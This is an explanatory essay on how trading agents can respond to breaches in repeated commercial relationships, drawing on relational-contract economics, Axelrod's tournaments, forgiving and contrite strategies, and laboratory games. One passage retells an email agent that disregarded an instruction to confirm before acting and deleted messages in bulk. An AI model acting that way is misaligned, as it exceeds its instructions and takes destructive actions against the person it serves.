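# How AI agents should respond to breach in ongoing commercial relationships

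## Why ongoing trade can hold without a court, and what a breach does to it

A breach is a failure, whatever the cause, to do what two parties agreed, such as delivering goods late or short, or not paying for them. After a one-off sale, the injured side can sue or write off the loss. If the two trade week after week, the injured side must also decide whether to continue, and on what terms. It might end trade for good, retaliate in kind, stop for a while, overlook the failure or ask for amends. Economists and lawyers have studied this choice among human traders for decades. It now also arises for LLM agents, which are large language models that act for a person or firm (the agent's principal) through tools such as messages, orders and payments.

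Agents still do little of the world's buying. Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026, although more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. But agents' orders are growing fast, and Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that those on the company's merchant network ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* that trade between different firms' agents is only beginning, and they expect supply-chain agents to negotiate prices and delivery terms.

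### A weekly trade

Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent trade once a week. The supplier ships a batch of parts and the buyer pays for it. The supplier can cheat by sending fewer or worse parts, and the buyer can cheat by keeping the parts without paying. The table shows what each earns in a week, with the buyer's figure first.

| | Supplier performs | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer performs | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
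| Buyer cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two meet only once, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other performs, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had performed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition changes the sum. Let δ, the continuation weight, stand for how much next week counts relative to this week, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines patience with the chance that trade goes on at all. Suppose also that each agent performs until the first breach it observes and never again after that, a rule known as grim trigger. An agent that keeps performing earns 3 every week, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that cheats now earns 5 this week and 1 in every later week, worth 5 + δ/(1− δ). Performing is at least as good when

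2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The 2 on the left is the gain from cheating (5 − 3). The right side is the discounted loss of 2 a week (3 − 1) from next week onwards. An agreement that passes this test is self-enforcing, because future trade is worth more to each side than the gain from cheating now. Economists also call it a relational contract.

A week's delay barely reduces the value of the next order, so δ is mostly the chance that there will be one. If that chance is 90%, the cheating party gains 2 and loses 18. If it is 40%, perhaps because the buyer's principal is about to change suppliers, the loss is only 1.33, which is less than the gain, and the agreement fails.

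Real trades are seldom so symmetrical, and one side can usually pay the other. The standard general model is that of Levin (2000), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2003. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, a survey with the same title, follows Levin in setting out the case of a buyer and a supplier. Each period the buyer commits to a fixed payment and promises a bonus b on top for good quality. The supplier then chooses the quality, and good quality costs it c. No court can verify quality, so no court can enforce the bonus either. The buyer checks what arrived with probability ρ. Two conditions follow:

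- The supplier delivers good quality if δ × (its future gain from continuing) ≥ c/ρ − b.
- The buyer pays the bonus if δ × (its future gain from continuing) ≥ b.

Adding them gives

δ × (S − S̃) ≥ c/ρ,

where S is the joint value of the relationship from the next period on and S̃ is what the two sides would have between them if it broke up. The bonus has cancelled out. How the future gain divides between the two sides therefore does not matter, only its total, because a buyer with a lot to lose can credibly promise a large bonus to a supplier with little to lose. Each side must also do at least as well inside the relationship as outside it.

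If the agents in the weekly trade notice cheating only half the time (ρ = 1/2), a cheater's expected loss halves, and the δ needed to sustain cooperation rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The value of the alternative also matters. *Relational Contracts*, Macchiavello and Morjaria's (2023) review of the empirical work, calls the two sides of the inequality the "temptation to deviate" and the "value of the relationship". The value of the relationship falls as the alternative improves. If a cheat could find a new partner at once and earn 2 a week instead of 1, the weekly trade would again need a δ of 2/3. If it could earn 3, no δ below 1 would be enough. Malcomson lists three things that keep the alternative worse for firms: investments that are useful only with this partner, knowledge of each other that outsiders lack, and other traders' wariness of a firm whose relationships end for no apparent good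 reason. An agent that can search thousands of listings in a minute may have less of the first two, so cooperation would depend heavily on the third.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. If each agent expects the other to cheat, cheating is the best reply at any δ. Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that the condition leaves out the payoff of 0 that a cheated party receives, though a trader would presumably be more cautious the worse that payoff is. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more often when the condition holds, but much less than the theory predicts. Cooperation also requires a shared understanding of what each party is supposed to do, which the condition assumes.

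### How firms settled disputes without the contract

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) found manufacturers trading in much this way nearly two decades before economists began to formalise the idea. Macaulay, a law professor, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Almost all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. When something went wrong, businessmen often negotiated a solution as if they had no contract, even when a detailed one specified what should happen. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," one purchasing agent said. Five of twelve purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had been in a case that went through trial.

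Businesspeople did not consider some legal breaches to be wrongdoing. A buyer who cancels an order legally owes the seller its expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept such cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected to the word "breach".

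Macaulay's explanation fits the inequality well. Sellers hoped for repeat orders, some buyers sent their suppliers "report cards", and word of a bad performance got around the trade. A lawsuit often meant a "divorce" between the firms. The kind of contract case that firms most often fought to the appeal courts came from dealers whose franchise the manufacturer had already terminated, so they had no future trade left to protect.

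The sample was small and, as Macaulay said, possibly biased, since 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food, textiles or petroleum products. Matthew Braham later criticised the lack of a proper sample and statistics. Macaulay pointed, in a reply reproduced in the *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, to many others who had found something similar in very different places. A bigger problem in applying his findings to AI agents is that part of the mechanism was personal. Salesmen and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for five to 25 years and had dinner together, and salesmen disliked facing an angry customer. Repeat orders and supplier ratings carry over to software agents, but these personal ties do not.

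The legal scholar Ian Macneil turned such observations into a general theory of contract. *Ian Macneil's Contribution to Contracts Scholarship* (Whitford, 1985) identifies two main messages in it. The first is that contracts range from discrete (buying petrol beside a motorway) to relational, and that the parties to a relational contract settle its terms as they go along. The second is that these parties also care about preserving the relationship for reasons beyond profit. *Essays on the Nature of Contract* (Macneil, 1979) adds that exchange needs some shared social structure, or nothing would stop a trader from simply taking the goods. The first message raises a problem for a pair of agents, because if the terms are still forming, the two may disagree in good faith about whether a breach has happened.

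### Why a payment might not arrive

The inequality assumes that each agent sees what the other did. But if a supplier's agent ships a batch and finds no payment a week later, it can't tell why from the unpaid invoice alone. The buyer's agent may have been unable to pay because its bank's payment service was down. It may have chosen not to pay because its principal planned no more orders, so it had no future trade to lose. That is strategic default, a breach by a party that could have performed but gained by not doing so. Or the buyer's agent may have paid, but the confirmation got lost and the supplier's system still lists the invoice as open. An outage calls for patience, a strategic default calls for some kind of sanction, and a lost confirmation only requires someone to check the bank account.

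Even with full access to the logs, it can be hard to tell whether a software agent was unable to perform or chose not to. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which LLM buyers and sellers trade repeatedly, keeps records of who owns and has promised what, because two negotiations can each look reasonable and still promise the same item to different buyers. The seller then cannot deliver to both, but only because it promised the item twice. Stewart Gloster and colleagues retell the case of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, who told an email agent to confirm before acting. The inbox was so large that the agent failed to attend to the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. An agent with a purchasing account could presumably cancel orders in the same way.

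Errors of this general kind are common. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that Visa had 22 shopping agents try to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The test measured how well agents chose products, not whether they kept agreements, so it is only a loose guide to how often an honest agent would breach.

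Noise is anything that makes an honest party fail or appear to fail. In a mistake in action, a party tries to perform but fails. For example, a seller mistakenly promises the same item to two buyers, and the one who doesn't receive it is worse off. In a mistake in observation, the party performs but the other side records a failure, so nobody has lost anything yet.

The mistake in observation can still do more damage, because the accused party does not know about it. An agent that failed to ship can see this in its own records and then accept some retaliation or offer amends. A buyer's agent whose payment confirmation was lost has no reason to think anything is wrong. If the supplier now holds back the next batch, the buyer's records show an unprovoked breach. If the buyer's agent then retaliates, both agents are on their way to earning 1 a week, even though both had performed.

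It also matters whether both sides can see the disturbance. A port closure is public, so the two agents can write off the week, or pause and restart on the same date. But the seller cannot see a count of damaged parts in the buyer's own warehouse. Macchiavello and Morjaria describe this problem for exported roses, where the buyer can refuse to pay and say that the flowers arrived in poor condition, the seller can say they arrived in good condition, and a court would struggle to decide between them.

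Levin showed that this difference changes what the parties can agree on. When both see the measure of performance, the best agreement can use the same incentive scheme in every period. When only one side sees it, self-enforcing agreements carry some risk of separation even if everyone keeps to them. This is roughly because a buyer who saves money by reporting bad quality will always report it unless doing so also hurts the buyer, as losing the supplier would.

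### What harshness costs

Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that an honest accident or a misreading looks like a breach. Under grim trigger, the first such week ends the relationship. If nothing else stops the trade, it lasts 20 weeks on average, and only about 7% of pairs get through a year, even though nobody has cheated. If the agents instead overlook half of all apparent breaches at random, the average life doubles to 40 weeks and about 27% of pairs get through the year. But they then also overlook half of all real cheating, which has the same effect as failing to notice it. Ignoring accidents, the δ needed to deter cheating rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

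Which rule is better depends on how often honest parties fail and how much future trade is at stake, because a harsher response deters more cheating but also ends more sound relationships by accident. At a δ of 0.9, both rules deter cheating, so the agents should forgive and keep more of the trade. Without accidents, the relationship would be worth 20 more than permanent mutual cheating. Counting only the trade lost through break-ups, that surplus falls to 16.3 under the milder rule and 13.8 under grim trigger. At a δ of 0.6, only grim trigger deters cheating.

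## Computer tournaments in which moves sometimes go wrong

An agent could follow many rules besides grim trigger and the milder rule that overlooks half of all apparent breaches. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod compared a larger number of rules in computer tournaments. Entrants submitted programs, and each program played every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the weekly trade (5, 3, 1 and 0). In these tournaments, performing is called "cooperating", and failing or refusing to perform is called "defecting". The first tournament drew 14 entries. According to Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, each match lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the whole contest five times to reduce the effect of luck. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the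 other player's previous move.

The second tournament had 62 entries from people who knew how the first had gone, and tit-for-tat won again. This time the players did not know when a match would end. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, quote the announced chance of ending as 0.346% after each move, a continuation weight of about 0.997. With so many more moves likely, even mild retaliation makes cheating unprofitable, so the tournament is a poor guide to trades that may soon end. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to five properties: it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives at once, does not aim to outscore its partner, and is simple.

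Grim trigger did much worse. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that it came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the lowest of the 39 entries that never defected first. Some programs defected occasionally to test whether they could exploit the other player. Tit-for-tat retaliated once and then cooperated again, but grim trigger defected for the rest of the match, and the other program usually stopped cooperating too. A threat of permanent punishment deters only a player who knows about it, and the programs had no way to announce their rules. Trading agents can announce theirs, so this weakness of grim trigger may not carry over to them, but its vulnerability to accidents does.

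### One error under grim trigger and tit-for-tat

In Axelrod's tournaments every move went through as intended. Suppose instead that each agent's move goes wrong with probability ε a week. Both moves go as planned with probability (1 − ε)², so the first error comes after

1/(1 − (1 − ε)²) weeks on average.

That is about 50 weeks at an error rate of 1%, 10 weeks at 5% and 5 weeks at 10%. The earlier example, with a 5% chance of an apparent breach each week, corresponds to an ε of about 2.5%, because either agent can fail. Under grim trigger, both agents stop performing soon after the first error, and each earns about 1 a week from then on.

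Tit-for-tat does not stop cooperating permanently, but it cannot end a cycle of retaliation by itself. Suppose both sides use it and the supplier fails to ship in week 1 by mistake. In week 2 the buyer withholds payment, while the supplier ships because the buyer paid in week 1. In week 3 the supplier withholds and the buyer pays. Each side alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, until another error occurs. That error may restore full cooperation, or it may leave both sides withholding and earning 1 each.

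In the long run this brings the average down to 2.25. The supplier's move in week 1 determines the buyer's in week 2, which determines the supplier's in week 3, and so on. A separate chain starts from the buyer's move in week 1. Every error flips one of the chains from performing to withholding or back, so each chain is in each state half the time. All four outcomes are therefore equally common, and the average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

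The error rate drops out of this formula because a lower rate lengthens the good spells and the bad spells in the same proportion. This is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, could show that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The damage takes time to build up, though. Two agents that start on good terms average about 2.76 over their first year with a 1% error rate, and about 2.40 with a 5% rate.

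The figure of 2.25 also depends on errors going both ways, and in trade they presumably go mostly one way. An agent may forget to pay, but it will rarely pay by accident while trying to withhold payment. If errors can only turn performance into breach, they can start a run of retaliation but never end one. Two tit-for-tat agents then end up like two grim-trigger agents, each earning 1 a week. At a 1% error rate, this takes about 150 weeks on average instead of 50, because the first error only makes the agents take turns withholding, and a second is needed before both withhold every week.

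### How much an agent can afford to overlook

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that overlooks each breach with a fixed probability q. If q is too large, the other player gains more by cheating than by cooperating.

Against ordinary tit-for-tat, the most tempting plan is to cheat once and then make up. The cheat gains 2 in the first week. In the second it performs while its partner retaliates, so it earns 0 instead of 3, and after that both perform again. Cheating does not pay if 2 ≤ 3δ, which requires a δ of at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. If the partner overlooks the breach with probability q, the expected loss shrinks to 3δ(1 − q). With δ close to 1, the condition is

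2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes generous tit-for-tat as answering only two thirds of defections, which means it overlooks one third. One third is the largest share of breaches an agent can overlook when δ is 1. For a lower δ the limit is 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 26% at a δ of 0.9 and zero at 2/3. The partner must also be unable to predict which breaches the agent will overlook, or it could cheat only when it knows the agent won't respond.

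Forgiving a third of breaches is enough to repair most of the damage. Take one of the chains of copied moves again. It breaks with probability ε at each move. Once broken, it mends with probability q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, because the next agent either forgives and performs as planned, or means to retaliate and performs by mistake. The share of moves in which the agents cooperate is the chance of mending divided by the sum of the two chances. With q = 1/3 this gives

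- at 1% errors, 0.337/(0.337 + 0.01), or about 97%;
- at 5% errors, 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5%.

Average earnings are 2.97 and 2.86 a week, compared with 2.25 for plain tit-for-tat. Generosity works nearly as well if errors can only spoil performance, with cooperation in 97% and 86% of moves, because the forgiving agent can end a quarrel without a lucky accident.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

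A generous agent forgives both deliberate and accidental breaches. Contrite tit-for-tat instead keeps track of who withheld first. Each agent starts in good standing. It falls into bad standing if it withholds without provocation, and returns to good standing by performing. It withholds only when it is in good standing and its partner is not, and doing so does not damage its own standing. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the rule to the economist Robert Sugden.

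An agent using win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, ignores who was to blame. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. In effect, it performs whenever both agents made the same move the week before.

The table shows the effects of a single mistake under three rules, with both agents using the same rule each time. The supplier fails to ship in week 1, and nothing else goes wrong. The table lists the buyer's earnings first.

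| Week | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The contrite supplier knows that it failed, so it ships in week 2 while the buyer withholds payment, and it does not retaliate in week 3. Each side earns 5 over the two weeks instead of 6, a combined loss of 2. Under generous tit-for-tat, a mistake sets off two retaliations on average, and the combined loss is 3. Contrition does not weaken deterrence, because a supplier that cheats deliberately meets the same retaliation as one that fails by mistake. Cheating is therefore unprofitable when δ is at least 2/3, just as under tit-for-tat.

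Under win-stay, lose-shift, the supplier has just earned 5, so it withholds again in week 2. The buyer has earned 0, so it switches to withholding. Both then earn 1 and switch back. Cooperation returns as quickly as under contrition, but the buyer bears the entire joint loss of 5. The supplier earns 6 over the two weeks, the same as if it had performed. Because it earns 5 of that in the first week, it is slightly better off for having cheated at any δ below 1. Boerlijst and colleagues state the general condition for the rule to be stable, which at these payoffs is 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, and no δ below 1 satisfies it. If cheating earned 3.5 instead of 5, any δ above 1/4 would satisfy the condition. The rule also does poorly against a partner that never performs, because it tries cooperation every second week and so alternates between earning 0 and 1.

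This makes the rule a poor choice for the weekly trade, despite its reputation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports the rule's "unexpected success" in evolutionary simulations, where successful rules multiplied and new ones arose by mutation. The rule does well there partly because it keeps exploiting partners that never retaliate. Tit-for-tat leaves such partners alone, so they can spread, and cheats can then exploit them. This advantage doesn't help a firm with only one supplier.

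### When the two sides disagree about what happened

Contrition depends on the party at fault knowing that it was at fault. Suppose the confirmation of the buyer's payment in week 1 gets lost, as in the earlier example. In week 2 the supplier ships nothing, while the buyer, which thinks both are in good standing, pays. In week 3 the buyer retaliates by withholding payment, while the supplier, which considers the matter settled, ships. The supplier then retaliates in week 4. Neither party's own records show that it was at fault, so the two keep alternating as they would under plain tit-for-tat, at an average of 2.5.

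Rules that do not depend on blame recover better from the misreading. Generous tit-for-tat eventually overlooks one of the retaliations. Under win-stay, lose-shift, one party withholds for a week, both withhold the next week, and then cooperation resumes.

*Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) proposes another remedy, a version of contrite tit-for-tat in which an agent that sees an unjustified breach asks a third party whether it happened. If the arbitrator confirms the breach, the accused party falls into bad standing and accepts one round of retaliation; otherwise, the accuser does. Both follow the ruling even if they think it is wrong, so a mistaken ruling still ends the quarrel within a round.

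The arbitrator imposes no penalty and need not be very accurate. When cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, and misperceptions are rare, the arbitrator must be right at least about 75% of the time. Below that, an agent does better to ignore breaches than to report them. An arbitrator that is right 90% of the time makes deliberate cheating unprofitable even if half of all attempts to cooperate fail without the agent's knowledge. A coin toss would not work, because rulings have to depend at least partly on what the parties did. Two trading agents could often use a bank's payment record or a carrier's delivery scan to establish this. A dispute over the quality of the goods would be harder to settle, since there may be no record that both accept.

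### Stopping for a fixed number of weeks

An agent could also suspend trade for a set period and then start again. Suppose that after any breach both sides withhold for k weeks and then both return to performing. A cheat gains 2 and then loses 2 (3 − 1) in each week of the suspension, so cheating does not pay if

2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

At a δ of 0.9, a cheat loses 1.8 from a one-week suspension, which is too little to deter cheating. A two-week suspension raises the loss to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is enough. One week is too short at any δ below 1. Two weeks are enough when δ is at least 0.62, and three are needed at 0.6. The necessary suspension grows without limit only as δ falls towards 1/2, and at that limit it becomes permanent, which is grim trigger.

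Tit-for-tat can deter breach with a single week of retaliation because the offender performs during that week. The offender then earns 0, which is 3 less than it would earn if both sides performed. In a suspension it would earn 1 and lose only 2. The injured side earns 5 during the week of retaliation, whereas in a suspension it would also lose 2.

Still, a short suspension compares well with the two rules in the earlier example, where apparent breaches occur in 5% of weeks and δ is 0.9. A two-week suspension keeps 18.4 of the possible surplus of 20, against 13.8 under grim trigger and 16.3 under the milder rule, and it still deters cheating. It keeps more because the relationship survives each accident, while grim trigger ends it at the first apparent breach and the milder rule ends it at the first one it does not overlook.

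This calculation assumes that both agents start and end the suspension on the same dates. If only the supplier knows of the breach, the buyer may begin a suspension of its own. A public event solves this problem, as in economists' models of price cartels. Otherwise the agent that suspends trade should tell its partner why and for how long.

Some tournament programs escalate their suspensions. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, included one called Gradual in tournaments that also had language models as players. Gradual answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on. After each punishment, it cooperates twice to signal that it is ready to resume cooperation. In the largest tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, which had no errors, a version of Gradual came ninth of 272.

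### Tournaments with errors

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the main remedies against each other. They added generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov to the programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and made moves go wrong at random. They also ran an "ecological" simulation, in which each program's share of the population rises or falls with its score, so programs that cope badly with errors gradually disappear.

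Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective as long as the other players had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even better once they had. Pavlov did not do well, with or without added generosity. The first two results fit the way these strategies work. A generous agent can end a quarrel with almost any partner that reciprocates. A contrite agent can make up for its own mistakes when it trades with a plain tit-for-tat agent. But if the partner makes a mistake, it treats the contrite agent's justified retaliation as a new offence, and the quarrel continues. Contrition therefore works best when both sides use it. The study covered only mistakes in action, however, and did not test mistakes in perception, which contrition handles worst.

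Other early work also favoured generosity. In a tournament that had noise from the start, the successful programs cooperated more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The sociologist Peter Kollock simulated players that sometimes misperceive each other's contributions. According to *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a forgiving rule did better in his simulations than one that retaliated in kind.

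Later tournaments with more entrants complicate this. When Knight and colleagues added 1% errors to Axelrod's second field, the overall rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the average player, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Otto Borufsen's program from the original tournament came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its partner looks random or hostile, and if so, it stops cooperating. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a larger tournament with 5% errors, in which DBS did best. DBS learns how its partner normally behaves so that it can tell an error from a real change of policy.

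Both programs use the partner's record to decide how to respond to a breach, but generous tit-for-tat responds the same way to a supplier's first late delivery in three years as to its tenth in a month. A trading agent that keeps full records could easily distinguish the two cases.

### Whether the rankings mean anything

A program's score depends on whom it plays, so a tournament win may reflect the other entrants more than the winner. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and Borufsen's program 31%. When the researchers added up to four of 209 newer programs, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added. But when they added all 209, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places,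 and tit-for-tat was not among the first 16. Many entrants to the second tournament had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat, which had won the first. Knight wrote in a post about the paper that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

Entrants can also collude. In an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and worked together to raise the scores of a chosen few, three of which took the top places. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) retells this case and reports the broadest test so far, with 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments of random size and composition. It found no single type of strategy that did well in every setting.

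Despite the findings above, grim trigger came fourth in the noisy tournaments with error rates below one half. Those rates were spread evenly between 0 and 50%, so about a quarter of all moves went wrong in a typical tournament. With that many errors, a partner's last move reveals little about its intentions, and there is little cooperation left to protect. Even a program that always defects made the top 15. For an agent whose orders failed a quarter of the time, fixing those failures would be more urgent than choosing how to retaliate.

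A rule's tournament results depend on which other programs enter, but this matters less for a pair of trading agents. The payoffs, δ and the error rate alone determine what two agents earn under a given rule and whether one would gain by cheating a partner that follows it. Tournaments also reward exploiting weak players. The top programs in Knight and colleagues' largest tournament cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit the weaker ones, but a buyer that exploits its only supplier will probably lose that supplier.

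A more theoretical objection comes from evolutionary biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that leaves nothing to chance) is stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, provided future payoffs matter enough. For example, among tit-for-tat players that make no errors, a player that always cooperates earns exactly as much as they do. Such players can become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, players that defect can spread.

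Occasional errors can help make a rule stable because they eventually produce every situation, so a rule that handles any of them badly scores lower. Boerlijst and colleagues, building on Sugden's proof, show that contrite tit-for-tat is stable under these conditions, while plain tit-for-tat never is. They also simulated populations in which everyone began by defecting, with a slightly higher temptation to cheat (5.5 instead of 5) and an error rate of 0.1%. Of 100 runs, 79 ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants, and the other 21 with a related cooperative rule.

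That reply has limits. Always defecting and grim trigger are also formally stable, although neither lasted long in the simulations. Contrite tit-for-tat stops being stable when players can misread each other's moves. Generous tit-for-tat copes with misreadings, but Boyd and Mathew point out that it can still be invaded indirectly. Players that always cooperate can spread among generous ones, and cheats can then spread among the unconditional cooperators. Something similar could happen among trading agents if developers copied whichever rule currently earned the most. Where nearly everyone keeps their agreements, an agent that never retaliates saves the cost of quarrels, but each firm that adopts one makes cheating a little more profitable.

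## Laboratory games in which people's choices misfire

How much a forgiving rule earns depends on how its partners behave, and tournament programs may not behave like real traders. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) paid 384 people at a Harvard laboratory to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors, and worked out which rules the players used.

In each round a player could give up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. The return on cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At a return of 2.5, two cooperators earn 3 each, a lone cheat earns 5, the cheated party loses 2 and two cheats earn nothing. These payoffs are close to those in the weekly trade. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8, so a relationship lasted about eight rounds on average. Each player then met a new partner.

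In the main sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it reversed their own choice, but not when it reversed their partner's. Both choices went through as intended in about 77% of rounds, so most relationships had at least one reversal.

At the lowest return, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the three higher returns they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59%. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate at the highest return. Cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% when one choice in 16 went wrong, but fell to 59% when one in eight did.

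### Inferring a rule from a person's choices

Nobody can observe a player's rule directly. Suppose the partner fails in round 3 and the player cooperates anyway in round 4. A tit-for-tat player would do this only by a slip, whereas a player who waits for two failures in a row would do it on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 candidate rules, some of them taken from players' own descriptions. They assumed that each player stuck to one rule but slipped with a fixed probability η. If a rule matches m of a player's n choices, the likelihood of those choices under that rule is

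(1 − η)ᵐ × ηⁿ⁻ᵐ.

At a slip rate of 10%, each extra choice that a rule explains makes the player's record nine times as likely, and three extra choices make it 729 times as likely. The method then finds the slip rate and mix of rules that best fit all players' choices together. Estimated slip rates were between 9% and 12%.

The method recovered the right mix of rules from simulated players, but it can miss rules that fewer than 5% of people use, and it cannot find rules that are not on its list. The list had no rules that forgive after three or more rounds of punishment, so some players counted as never forgiving may only have been slow to forgive.

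### Leniency and forgiveness

Leniency means waiting for a second or third breach before punishing. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. The table shows the estimated percentage of players using each rule at each return, with one choice in eight going wrong. A bad round is one in which either player defected.

| Rule | Lenient | Forgiving | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
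|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | no | yes | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Retaliate once after two breaches in a row | yes | yes | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| Retaliate once after three breaches in a row | yes | yes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Retaliate twice after one breach | no | yes | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Retaliate twice after two breaches in a row | yes | yes | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
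| Grim trigger | no | no | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | yes | no | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | yes | no | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 |
| Always defect | – | – | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 |
| Defect first, then tit-for-tat | – | – | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Lenient rules made up 18% of the total at the lowest return and 60% to 63% at the three higher returns. The raw choices show the same pattern, with players at the three higher returns cooperating again after about two thirds of first breaches. At the highest return they did so after 66%, compared with 42% in the sessions without errors, and many said afterwards that they had assumed the first breach was an error. Forgiveness was rarer. Players who had begun to punish resumed cooperating in the next round 15% to 18% of the time at the two lower returns and about a third of the time at the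 two higher ones. No one appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift.

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each rule against the estimated mix of players to see which earned the most points. At the lowest return, always defecting did best. At a return of 2.5, the best rule in use was retaliating twice after two breaches in a row, which earned 14.72 points per relationship, compared with 14.64 for tit-for-tat, 12.33 for grim trigger and 11.33 for always defecting. At a return of 4, retaliating once after two breaches did best, earning 29.67 points, compared with 29.01 for tit-for-tat and 23.99 for grim trigger.

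Leniency therefore added little to what tit-for-tat already earned. The lenient version of grim trigger, which waits for three bad rounds but never forgives, also came close to the top at a return of 2.5, with 14.67 points. At this error rate, two honest players using it would keep cooperating for about 100 rounds on average, compared with about four under plain grim trigger, so they rarely needed to forgive in relationships of eight rounds. In these short games, a strategy only had to be lenient or forgiving to do well, and plain grim trigger is neither. A trade that runs for years would eventually need forgiveness as well as leniency.

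### Saying what one had intended

In those games, a player whose choice misfired could not tell the partner. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) used the same error and continuation rates, with returns of 1.5 and 2, and had 312 players at the University of Nottingham. In some sessions, players sent a message with each choice stating which option they had chosen. The partner saw the message next to the actual move, and players could lie.

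Messages were true 78% of the time at the higher return and 68% at the lower, but most excuses were false. When a move came out as a defection and the player claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true only 24% of the time at the higher return and 8% at the lower. A modest number of liars can produce most of the excuses, because a player who cheats and denies it uses the excuse in seven rounds out of eight, while an honest cooperator needs it in one out of eight. Over 90% of players lied at least once, though most lied in 30% of their messages or fewer.

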